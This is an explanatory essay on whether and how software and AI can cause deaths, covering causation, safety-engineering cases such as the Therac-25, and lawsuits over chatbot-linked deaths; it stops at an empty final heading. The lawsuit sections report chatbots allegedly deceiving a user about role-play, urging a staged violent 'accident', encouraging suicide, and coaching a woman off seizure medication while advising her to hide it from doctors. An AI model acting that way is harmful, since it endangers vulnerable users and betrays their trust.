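# Whether and how software could cause human deaths

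## What it means for software to cause a death

People new to the debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often ask how a program could kill anybody. Software harms people only through something else that its output sets in motion. A computer takes in data, processes it and puts out text, images, numbers or electrical signals, none of which can injure anyone alone. Safety engineers came to this answer when computers began to run aircraft, chemical plants and medical machines, decades before the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in 2022. It applies to AI with little change because AI is software.

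Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has worked on system safety for nearly 40 years, wrote in a column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that software cannot catch fire or explode. It "simply releases bits", she wrote, and physical harm usually takes physical energy. She describes the connection between software and the physical world as a loop. A controller, which may be a program or a person, compares the current state of a process with the desired state and sends a signal. An actuator turns the signal into a physical change, sensors report the new state, and the loop repeats. Leveson therefore argues that nobody can judge a program safe or unsafe in isolation. A navigation program that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5.

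### Three channels

Leveson uses "actuator" for devices, other software and human beings. These need different safeguards, so it helps to distinguish them and to reserve the word for devices.

An actuator is a device, such as a valve, a motor or a radiation beam, that turns a computer's output into a physical effect. The standard case of software causing death through an actuator is the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation-therapy machine whose software gave patients lethal overdoses.

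Software can also act on another computer system. A program might feed false readings to the computer that runs a water plant, or wipe a hospital's records. This hurts nobody until the other computer drives a device or misleads a person. By acting through other computers, a program can reach equipment that nobody meant to connect it to.

The remaining way software can cause a death is through a person, as when a doctor gives a dose shown on a screen or a poisoner follows a chatbot's recipe. Hardy, in *Software and System Safety*, observes that computers both control critical functions and supply the information on which people base safety decisions, so software may contribute to an accident directly or indirectly. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023), in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, goes further, arguing that an AI system that relied on people for every physical step could still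 be catastrophically dangerous if it could manipulate or pay them.

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson claim in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that digital intelligence has so far acted on the physical world only through human hands. That fits a chatbot in a browser window but not software in general. Leveson dates the direct control of dangerous machinery by software from about 1980 and says that software now controls most systems. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, names both robots that a very capable AI could take over by hacking and a couple of human assistants with access to a biology laboratory. These examples show that routes exist, but not whether a given program could use them.

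### What "cause" means

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the "but-for" test is by far the dominant test of causation in the English-speaking legal tradition. Under this test, an act is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Software's output is therefore a cause of a death if the person would not have died without that output.

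Suppose the software in a hospital pump sets the flow of a drug ten times too high. The nurse, who has six other patients, confirms the figure without reading it. The manufacturer had left out a mechanical limit on the flow to save money, and the patient has weak kidneys. If the patient would have lived without any one of these factors, each passes the but-for test and is a cause of the death. Most accidents have several causes like this, so the software can still be a cause even if the nurse should have noticed the error. Legal liability works in much the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts commonly hold each contributor fully liable when several factors were necessary together, and they do not excuse a defendant because the victim was unusually frail.

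If a responsible adult later does the harm freely, independently and on purpose, the law usually regards the chain of causation from the earlier contributor as broken. A later person's carelessness does not break it. This rule belongs to proximate cause, which determines who is legally responsible for a harm. The but-for test concerns cause in fact, and so does the question of whether software can kill people. If a murderer needed a chatbot's instructions to kill, the murderer is guilty of the murder, and the instructions are still a cause in fact of the death.

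The but-for test is known to give an absurd result when two things would each have been enough to produce the harm. Neither was necessary, so neither counts as a cause. A similar problem arises when someone uses AI to plan an attack, because the attacker might have found the same page in a library if the chatbot had refused. The law would still count the help he used as a cause. For preventing deaths, however, the useful measure is what researchers call uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than with the other means available. The test also covers only one death at a time. If a driving program causes one crash and prevents ten, applying the test to that crash will not reveal the ten it prevented.

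A program can cause a death without intent or consciousness. The encyclopedia's examples of questions about cause in fact are whether smoking causes cancer and whether hydrogen caused an explosion, and neither smoking nor hydrogen has intentions. Intent matters to blame, and in law it can extend liability to remote harms, while consciousness matters to whether something can be a culprit at all.

### Written programs and trained models

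In an ordinary program, a person has written each instruction. If the pump's software multiplies where it should divide, engineers can feed it the same inputs, reproduce the overdose, trace the calculation to the faulty line and correct it. But Leveson reports that of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen, none came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. The requirements themselves were at fault. Engineers also cannot find every fault beforehand by testing every case, because there can be too many. One estimate gave an aircraft collision-avoidance system 10^40 possible states.

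An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the process. The model is a network of simple processing units in layers, and each connection between units has a strength, which is a number called a weight. During training, the model produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights so that the next output will be a little better. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. They write the code that runs the training and the arithmetic, but the model's reply to a question about drug doses depends on weights that no developer wrote.

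If such a model recommends a fatal dose, engineers have no faulty line of code to correct. Inside the model, they find what Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, calls "vast matrices of billions of numbers" in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He repeats a colleague's remark that people grow these systems more than they build them. Engineers can train the model further on better examples, change its standing instructions or add a filter that blocks certain answers. They can then ask the question again, but a right answer shows only that the fix worked for the wordings they tried, and another wording may bring the fault back. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes a related weakness in safeguards against misuse, which is that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

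Although a model has no line to correct, researchers can partly see inside it, if not as completely as an engineer can read a written program. Amodei's 2025 essay largely describes progress in doing this. Researchers at his company found over 30 million "features" in one of its models, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and they could turn a feature up or down and watch the behaviour change. In one exercise, a team deliberately planted a flaw in a model, and several other teams worked out what was wrong, some of them with these tools. But Amodei also thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the features found so far would be a small fraction of the total.

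### How a model becomes an agent

An AI model by itself turns one input into one output. A language model, for instance, turns text into text. An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions towards a result, using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a robot. The step from model to agent is small.

When a user asks a model to repair a broken program, the ordinary code around the model, which developers call scaffolding, sends it the request along with a list of tools and the format for calling each one. The model returns a request in that format to run the tests. The scaffolding runs them and adds the result, such as an error in a particular file, to the model's input. The model then returns a request to open the file, then a correction, then another request to run the tests. This cycle continues until the model returns a final answer or reaches a limit set by the developer.

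Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop, based on feedback from their environment. It distinguishes them from workflows, in which developers lay out every route the system can take in advance. An agent's route depends on what the model returns at each round. This makes agents useful for jobs whose steps nobody can list beforehand, but it also means errors can compound from round to round, so the paper advises extensive testing in a closed-off environment. Simon Willison's *Designing agentic loops* (2025) suggests thinking of coding agents as brute-force tools that run their code, correct the errors and try again until something works.

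The same loop can also use tools that are capable of causing harm. If a developer replaces the test runner with an email account, a login to another company's server or a motor controller, the same kind of text output reaches a person, the server or a motor.

### What it means to say that a program has a goal

In AI research, a "goal" usually means an outcome that a system's actions reliably steer towards, whether or not the system feels or wants anything. The word causes confusion here because in everyday speech, having a goal implies wanting something.

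The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, explained the idea with a chess computer. Its opponent can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win and working out its best move. The opponent could in principle predict them from the electronics or the program, but both are too complicated for this to be practical. The prediction works whether or not the computer really has desires, and Dennett noted that the computer can still beat someone who refuses to describe it this way.

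*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that a goal such as "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description ("if the room is colder than the setting, switch on the heating") and the description by goal ("keep the room near the setting") are about equally simple, and either will do. For a program that plays the board game Go at a high level, the description by goal is one short sentence, while the mechanical description is a huge list of weights.

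Orseau and colleagues turned this into a calculation. They took a triangle moving about a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and compared two explanations of its path. The triangle could be an agent, which is heading for one of the balloons and mostly takes the best step towards it. Or it could be a device, which follows a fixed rule that depends only on its last move and on what lies in the next cell. There are about 10^14 such rules. Let G be the probability of the observed path averaged over the four goals, and D its probability averaged over the rules. If the two explanations start out equally likely, the probability that the triangle is an agent is G / (G + D). If G is ten times D, that comes to 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Orseau and colleagues found that some paths were better explained by an agent and others by a device.

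The number depends on which goals and rules the observer thought of, and critics object to this. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This seems right for borderline cases, and it hardly matters whether a thermostat "really" has a goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) defends an "as-if" reading, on which it is enough that the thermostat behaves as though it were an agent. For safety, a more practical question is whether the system still reaches the same outcome when people put obstacles in its way. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar test, by Chiappetta and Mahari, which checks whether a system's goal stays stable when instructions are ambiguous, when someone tries to divert it, and over many turns. A chess program easily passes the practical version without feeling anything, because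 it finds another line of attack when one is blocked.

### Four positions and three cruxes

People who have thought about AI and human deaths tend to hold one or more of four positions:

- Software kills when it fails: a fault or an error passes through a machine, or through a person relying on it, and someone dies although nothing was aiming at that.
- People are the danger, either because they intend harm and use AI to bring it about, which is misuse, or because they trust its output when they should not.
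- A capable system pursuing goals is the danger, because its goals may be misaligned, meaning different from what its makers or users intended, and because very different goals could lead it to seek the same means, such as money or staying switched on (a claim known as instrumental convergence).
- AI is a tool that people can control, with risks that engineering, law and ordinary caution can manage as they do for other machinery.

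Most of these views are compatible. Someone can believe that software kills when it fails and that people misuse it, and think both problems manageable. The sharp conflict is between viewing software as a controllable tool and viewing it as a system that is dangerous because it pursues goals. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that they also clustered around these two views.

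The positions differ on three questions, each of which would change someone's conclusion if it were settled. The first is whether software can affect the physical world, particularly when it has no body and nobody has connected it to a machine. The second is whether an AI system would take harmful actions, whether by mistake, on a person's orders or in pursuit of a goal that nobody meant it to have. The third is whether people could stop it in time. The fear of ordinary software failure depends little on the third question, since a pump run by faulty software can kill a patient before anyone switches it off. The fear that a goal-pursuing system will kill on a large scale assumes that the system can affect the physical world, that it would take harmful actions and that people couldn't stop it in time. If any of these assumptions is clearly false, the fear is unfounded.

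## Deaths from software that failed

Safety engineers have studied deaths involving software since the 1980s, and many see AI as a new component in a familiar problem. On this view, a program can kill without being intelligent if it is faulty and connected to something dangerous, and no other safeguard prevents the harm. *Software safety* (1986), an early survey of the field, traces the problem to the use of computers to control safety-critical processes in real time.

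To prevent such deaths, engineers assume that the program will fail. They look for single points of failure (parts whose failure alone can cause an accident) and add interlocks (devices that block a dangerous action unless some condition holds). An interlock protects best when it doesn't depend on the program it guards against.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer in two ways. For shallow tumours, it aimed an electron beam at the patient, and magnets spread the beam to a safe strength. For deep tumours, it produced X-rays by firing an electron beam with about 100 times the current at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The main danger was that the machine would fire the high-current beam at a patient without the target in place.

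*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accident in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-ray, saw her mistake, and quickly changed it to "e" for electron, as she had often done before. The program had already begun to set the magnets for the first entry, which took about eight seconds, and a coding error made it check for corrections only at the start of that period. Another part of the program read the correction and turned the turntable to the electron position. The beam was now set for X-rays and the turntable for electrons, but the screen showed "beam ready".

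When the operator started the treatment, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manual did not explain. The display also wrongly indicated a large underdose, because the beam had overwhelmed the sensors. Harmless stoppages were common, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient, who had felt something like an electric shock, was getting up to fetch help when the beam came on again. His prescribed dose was 180 rads, but simulations later suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months after the treatment. On 11 April the same fault caused an overdose that killed another patient at the hospital within three weeks.

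Leveson and Turner count six overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, from only 11 installed machines. The last, in Yakima, Washington, was caused by a different coding error. The program checked the turntable only when a counter was not zero. The counter could hold no number above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed a button while the counter was at zero. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April from complications related to the overdose. The machine contributed to three deaths, including this one.

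An older model, the Therac-20, contained the error behind the Tyler deaths but injured nobody, because independent hardware circuits prevented the beam from starting. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students began to use it, and he traced this to their unusual ways of editing the settings. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had replaced such circuits with software in the Therac-25. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, yet put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10^-11, without justification.

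AECL also dismissed the warnings. After the first overdose, a hospital physicist asked whether the machine could have delivered an unspread beam, and the company's engineers told him it was impossible. After the second, they blamed a switch, though they could not make it fail. They altered it and claimed that safety had improved at least 100,000-fold. In February 1986 AECL told the Yakima hospital, where a patient had suffered unexplained burns, that there had apparently been no similar injuries. Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, exposed the fault by practising the edit with the operator until he could type it fast enough to reproduce the error. AECL's first remedy was to tell hospitals to pull off the cursor-up key and tape over its contacts. Its final plan added hardware that would stop the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the program did.

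### The Patriot clock

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. It wounded another 97, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot air-defence battery guarding the area did not fire. The US General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the battery's clock.

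After a Patriot radar first detected a missile, the computer predicted where it would appear next and searched only that part of the sky, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and on the time. The clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the system was switched on, and the program had to convert this count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, much as one third has none in decimal, and the computer kept only 24 binary digits. From GAO's figures, the lost digits cost about 0.0000000954 seconds per tick. After 100 hours the error was:

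- 100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks
- 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 seconds = about 0.343 seconds

GAO puts the resulting shift in the range gate at 687 metres, which implies a missile travelling at 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere the report gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the shift about 575 metres. The battery would have missed the Scud with either shift, since the system lost its targets once the shift reached about 137 metres, after about 20 hours of running.

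*Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), by the mathematician Robert Skeel, explains why the errors in two clock readings did not cancel when the software subtracted one reading from the other. Programmers had introduced a more accurate conversion in some parts of the software but not in others, so the readings no longer had the same error.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of operation. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for that long, since the Patriot's designers had expected it to spend only a few hours in one place. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected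 software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Here an enemy missile caused the death, and the software failed to prevent it. The software failure passes the but-for test only if a working Patriot battery would have destroyed the Scud. Nobody can establish that, and critics have long disputed how often Patriots destroyed the Scuds they did engage.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The program in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes did what its designers had specified. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up when the plane was already flying nose-high. Boeing added a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could move the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. It acted on only one of the plane's two sensors for measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

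Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee reported in 2019 that mechanics had fitted a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Because of this reading, the flight-control software MCAS moved the tail to push the nose down. The captain corrected this with a switch on his control column, but MCAS could act again five seconds after he released it because the reading was still false. This happened more than 20 times before the crew lost control. The committee listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor, the absence of MCAS from the pilots' manuals and poor records of the same fault on the previous flight.

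On 10 March 2019 the same function brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, with 157 people on board. Soon after take-off, the two sensors' readings differed by about 59 degrees. The crew used the cutout switches to disconnect the motor that moved the tail, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail back by hand. They reconnected the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators attributed the sensor's failure to an electrical fault and US investigators to a bird strike, but they agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down in response to the sensor's false reading.

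The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that when Boeing tested how pilots responded to an unexpected movement of the tail, it did not include the alarms that a failed sensor would also set off. The written requirements did not account for the alarms the crews faced. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, shuts off if they disagree, and acts only once for each event.

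### The test car in Tempe

None of these programs had learned its behaviour from data. The car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 was different. It was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, including a trained classifier that sorted objects into types such as vehicle, bicycle and pedestrian. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crossing. The NTSB's 2019 report gives the sequence:

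| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the system predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detected her; no predicted path |
| 5.2 | Other | Predicted that she was stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Predicted that she was stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Prediction switched between stationary and moving along the next lane |
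| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that she was stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Found her partly in the car's path; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Found her fully in its path; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Began to slow gently and sounded an alert |

The system detected her when she was more than 100 metres away. But whenever it changed its classification of her, it stopped using its record of her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road. It also treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

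At 44 miles per hour, a car braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 28 metres to stop. This car covered that distance in 1.4 seconds, so it could still have stopped when the label changed to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact. Engineers had deliberately programmed the one-second delay to prevent the car from braking for false alarms. The Volvo also came with its own automatic emergency brake, which Uber's setup disabled whenever the experimental system was driving. In simulations the NTSB reported, that brake would have avoided the collision in most variants.

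This fits the engineers' account closely. The trained classifier made the errors, but the way written rules handled the changing label led to a fatal plan. Uber had also removed an independent safeguard, much as AECL had. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the inattention of the human operator, who was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's weak safety procedures among the contributing factors.

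### Deaths on the road since then

Official US figures on more recent deaths combine driverless cars with cars that have driver assistance, in which a person must watch the road and be ready to take over. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report serious crashes in which either kind of system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. A report does not mean the system was at fault. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding driver in San Francisco killed a person by hitting a line of stopped cars, one of which was an empty driverless Waymo taxi.

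NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, before closing it in April 2024. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a part. The agency could not calculate a rate of such crashes per mile because it did not have comparable figures for how far people drove with Autopilot on.

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of travel by Waymo's driverless taxis with human driving in the same cities. They found that the taxis had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. This is good evidence that the taxis injure fewer people, though the researchers work for or with Waymo, which sells the rides.

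It provides much less evidence about deaths, which are too rare to compare reliably. US roads had 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2023, so average human drivers would have had about 0.7 deaths over Waymo's distance. Even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive about 240 million miles before we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was below that average. That distance is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3, divided by the average death rate per mile. City streets also differ from the highways included in the national figure. Still, many engineers consider the effect on total deaths the right standard for judging a technology that occasionally kills.

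### Attempts to count

In *Computer-related accidental death* (1994), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie tried to count every such death worldwide up to the end of 1992. He arrived at about 1,100, with a margin of error nearly as large as the figure. He attributed about 4 per cent to physical faults in the equipment, 3 per cent to software errors and 92 per cent to problems in how people and computers interacted. The last group included the 290 people killed in 1988 when the crew of a US warship mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down.

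Three per cent of 1,100 is 33 deaths, and two of the cases above account for almost all of them, with 28 at Dhahran and two or three from the Therac-25. If the corrected Patriot software had arrived two days earlier, the software share might have been close to zero. The split also depends on how one separates software errors from human ones. The 737 MAX crashes would be hard to classify, since the code met its specification and the pilots could not cope with the result. MacKenzie stressed that a design flaw is rarely the only cause of such accidents, and he called his data inadequate.

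In *Hi-tech, low tech, best tech*, a review of MacKenzie's later book, Laithwaite thought it too obvious to be worth concluding that fewer than 2,000 computer-related deaths worldwide were not a major cause of death. But the total includes only deaths in which somebody noticed the computer's part, and in hospitals it is often doubtful that anyone would.

The Abbott Lifecare 4100 is a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers. Nurses had to enter the concentration of the drug. If a nurse entered 1 milligram per millilitre for a cassette that contained 5, the pump delivered five times the dose it displayed. A 19-year-old woman died after a Caesarean section, probably because of such an error. The hospital tested 75 of its pumps and found no malfunction that could explain the overdose.

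Reports over 12 years contained between five and eight deaths from such errors. The true number is probably higher, because hospitals report few of the accidents that happen in them. Earlier research had put the share reported at between 1.2 and 7.7 per cent, so the estimate divides the known deaths by each of these figures:

| Known deaths | If hospitals report 7.7% | If hospitals report 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
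| 5 | 65 | 417 |
| 8 | 104 | 667 |

The published range is therefore 65 to 667 deaths among 22 million patients, or between about 1 in 338,000 and 1 in 33,000. Most of the spread comes from the reporting rate, which changes the estimate more than sixfold, while uncertainty about known deaths changes it by a factor of 1.6. The reporting rates are for hospital accidents in general, and staff may be more likely to report a death than a minor injury. If so, even the lower figure could be too high. But Leveson and Turner cite a government study finding that US regulators knew of less than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals.

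Estimates for a whole health service involve even more guesswork. In *Computer Bugs in Hospitals*, Thomas and Thimbleby (2018) estimate that faulty computer systems contribute to 880 deaths a year in England. They start from an estimate of 440,000 American deaths a year involving preventable errors, scale it to the British population to get 88,000, and assume that computers play a part in 1 per cent. Published figures for the share of reported incidents that involve computers range from 0.2 to 25 per cent, which would put the number of deaths anywhere from 176 to 22,000. The estimate of 880 is a reason to think the problem could be large, but it isn't a measurement.

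### How far the position reaches

The four cases prove that software can kill people, and the Tempe crash shows that a trained component can be part of the cause. They also give good reason to think that the old remedies still work on AI. For example, an emergency brake can stop a car without correcting a classifier's mistakes or even using its output.

An independent safeguard requires engineers to know where the danger is. In the Therac-25 the danger was the beam, which a circuit could block. An interlock is harder to place on an AI agent that can send emails, run code and log in to other computers. The engineers' account applies to such an agent only to the extent that somebody can list the harmful things it might do.

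These deaths also don't show that software would kill in pursuit of a goal. MCAS comes closest, since it pushed the nose down again each time the pilot raised it. But like a thermostat, it only repeated one response to one reading. When the Ethiopian crew disconnected the motor, MCAS had no other way to move the tail. A system that searched for another way would be a different kind of danger, and we can't estimate how likely it is from ordinary failures, however many there are.

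The number of people each program could kill was also limited by what it was connected to. A Therac-25 could injure the patient on its table, and MCAS could kill the people on one plane and anyone beneath it. Running the same program on many machines raises that limit, because every machine has the same fault. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, when airlines had nearly 400 of them in service.

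## Deaths through people who use or trust AI

Many people who accept that AI can kill think that a program has no purposes of its own, so it becomes deadly only when somebody uses it to do harm or believes it when it is wrong. The law professor Anat Lior expressed part of this view in the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*, a report on a man who died after two months of conversations with a chatbot. She said that people can mistake a chatbot for a conscious being, but that it is built from data and has no agenda. The view covers both a patient who trusts bad advice and a commander who launches a drone that finds its own targets.

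### The lawsuits over chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after long conversations with a companion chatbot from the company Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, which had a licensing deal with it. In May 2025 a federal court dismissed her claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of her claims proceed, including wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. Garcia (2025) told a US Senate committee that her son's death was avoidable. A trial might have tested that claim, but media reports in January 2026 said the companies had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, according to The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini*.

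Most of the later suits are against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide over several months. His father said that Adam would be alive "but for ChatGPT", which is also the legal test of cause in fact. OpenAI confirmed that the chat logs were authentic but said they lacked full context, according to Business Today's *Parents sue OpenAI after 16-year-old's suicide, say ChatGPT became his 'suicide coach'* (2025). The company also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, but it denies responsibility for the death.

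Some of the suits concern other kinds of death. The estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of the son who killed her and then himself. In May 2026 the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old in Texas, alleged that he had died of an accidental overdose after following ChatGPT's advice about drugs. In October the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, sued over his suicide. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their claim that he began by asking about Stoic philosophy and that ChatGPT steered him towards nihilism over three months. They say that 23 days before he died he asked it about ending his life, and that it alerted nobody.

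Eight US states have also filed suits alleging that ChatGPT harmed users, according to a Reuters report cited in Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). In November a girl's parents sued Google, alleging that she had used its chatbot Gemini on a school laptop to plan her suicide. The girl, who was 13 when she began using the chatbot, survived. CNA's *Google faces claims student used AI chat on US school laptop* reports that Google is reviewing the claims and will switch Gemini off by default for school students' accounts.

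### Jonathan Gavalas

Jonathan Gavalas was 36 and worked at his father's business in Florida. According to the complaint his family filed against Google in March 2026, he started using Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, travel and video games. He moved on to a voice version that responds to emotion in the user's voice, then paid $250 a month for Google's most capable model. Its replies soon read like those of a romantic partner, and he came to believe that Gemini was conscious and in captivity. According to the complaint, he once asked Gemini whether they were role-playing, and it answered no.

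In late September the chatbot allegedly told Gavalas to go to a real storage centre near Miami International Airport, intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot that would become the chatbot's body, and stage a "catastrophic accident" that left no witnesses. There was no such robot, but Gavalas drove there with knives and tactical gear. According to the complaint, nobody was attacked only because no truck appeared. He went back on 1 October, when the chatbot told him the body was in a numbered room, and again came home without it.

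The next day, according to the complaint, Gemini's messages presented death as a way for Gavalas to join the chatbot. According to *The Rabbit Hole*, Beck's report based on the court filings, Gavalas wrote that he was terrified, and the replies comforted him and encouraged him to continue. He died by suicide that day.

Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. In its motion to dismiss the case, Google adds that one referral came during one of the last exchanges, and that when Gemini tried to end a conversation, Gavalas replied that it had misunderstood him. A company representative described the conversations as fantasy role-play. The family alleges that no self-harm detection was triggered, and that Google's systems flagged the account for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks without restricting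 it. Parts of both accounts could be true, since a model can give a hotline number in one reply and resume the story in the next. The judge had not ruled on the motion when Beck wrote.

The Miami Herald found that Gavalas had other troubles: his wife was divorcing him, he faced a domestic violence charge and the mortgage had gone unpaid. Under the but-for test, Gemini's output was a cause of his death if he would not have died without it, even if these troubles were also causes. It probably was a cause, if the quoted messages are genuine and representative, because his apparent reason for dying was to join an AI wife, and that story developed in the conversation. But the complaint quotes selected passages, not whole transcripts, and a man under that much strain might have come to harm some other way.

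### Bowen Wan

Neither Bowen Wan nor anyone else involved in her case wanted her to die. She was a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had lived with epilepsy since she was 14. In November 2025 Amazon told her it was eliminating her job, and she worried that her seizure medicine was affecting her speech in interviews. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about taking less of the medicine.

IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026) reports the allegations in a suit her parents filed on 27 October. They say ChatGPT first recommended medical supervision, but then produced a schedule that took her from her full dose to nothing in about 25 days. They say it also advised her not to tell her doctors, praised her for refusing a blood test, and attributed her confusion and missing time to her brain adjusting. When she reported a seizure and trouble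 speaking on 9 February, it allegedly encouraged her to continue. She died on or about 12 February. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP).

OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking". It said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, that Wan had used an older model, GPT-4o, and that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT the day after Wan's estimated death, as it had announced two weeks earlier. No court has ruled on the allegations, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026).

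To apply the but-for test, we first have to ask whether Wan would have stopped the medicine without ChatGPT. Both the idea and the reason for it were hers. But Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026) reports that the New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 of the messages and found that she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. Someone determined to stop regardless would hardly have expressed concern so often. Her neurologist told the Times that he would not have considered reducing the drug.

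Wan might have died even if she had kept taking the medicine, since SUDEP sometimes kills people who take theirs. According to a 2017 guideline from the American Academy of Neurology, SUDEP kills about 1 in 1,000 adults with epilepsy per year, or about 1 in 12,000 in any given month. Wan's epilepsy was severe, so her risk was higher, but even at ten times the average, a death that month would have been an unlikely coincidence. A test after her death found the drug at about one-fifth of the lowest level at which it usually works. Together, this is fairly strong evidence, though not proof, that stopping the medicine contributed to her death.

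Her parents argue that OpenAI could have prevented her death. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they point to the company's published rules, which forbid its models to reproduce copyrighted text whatever the user asks but make the guidance on medical advice easier to override. They say the fair comparison is with a ChatGPT that kept to its first answer and told her to see a doctor, not with a world without chatbots.

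### How much the cases prove

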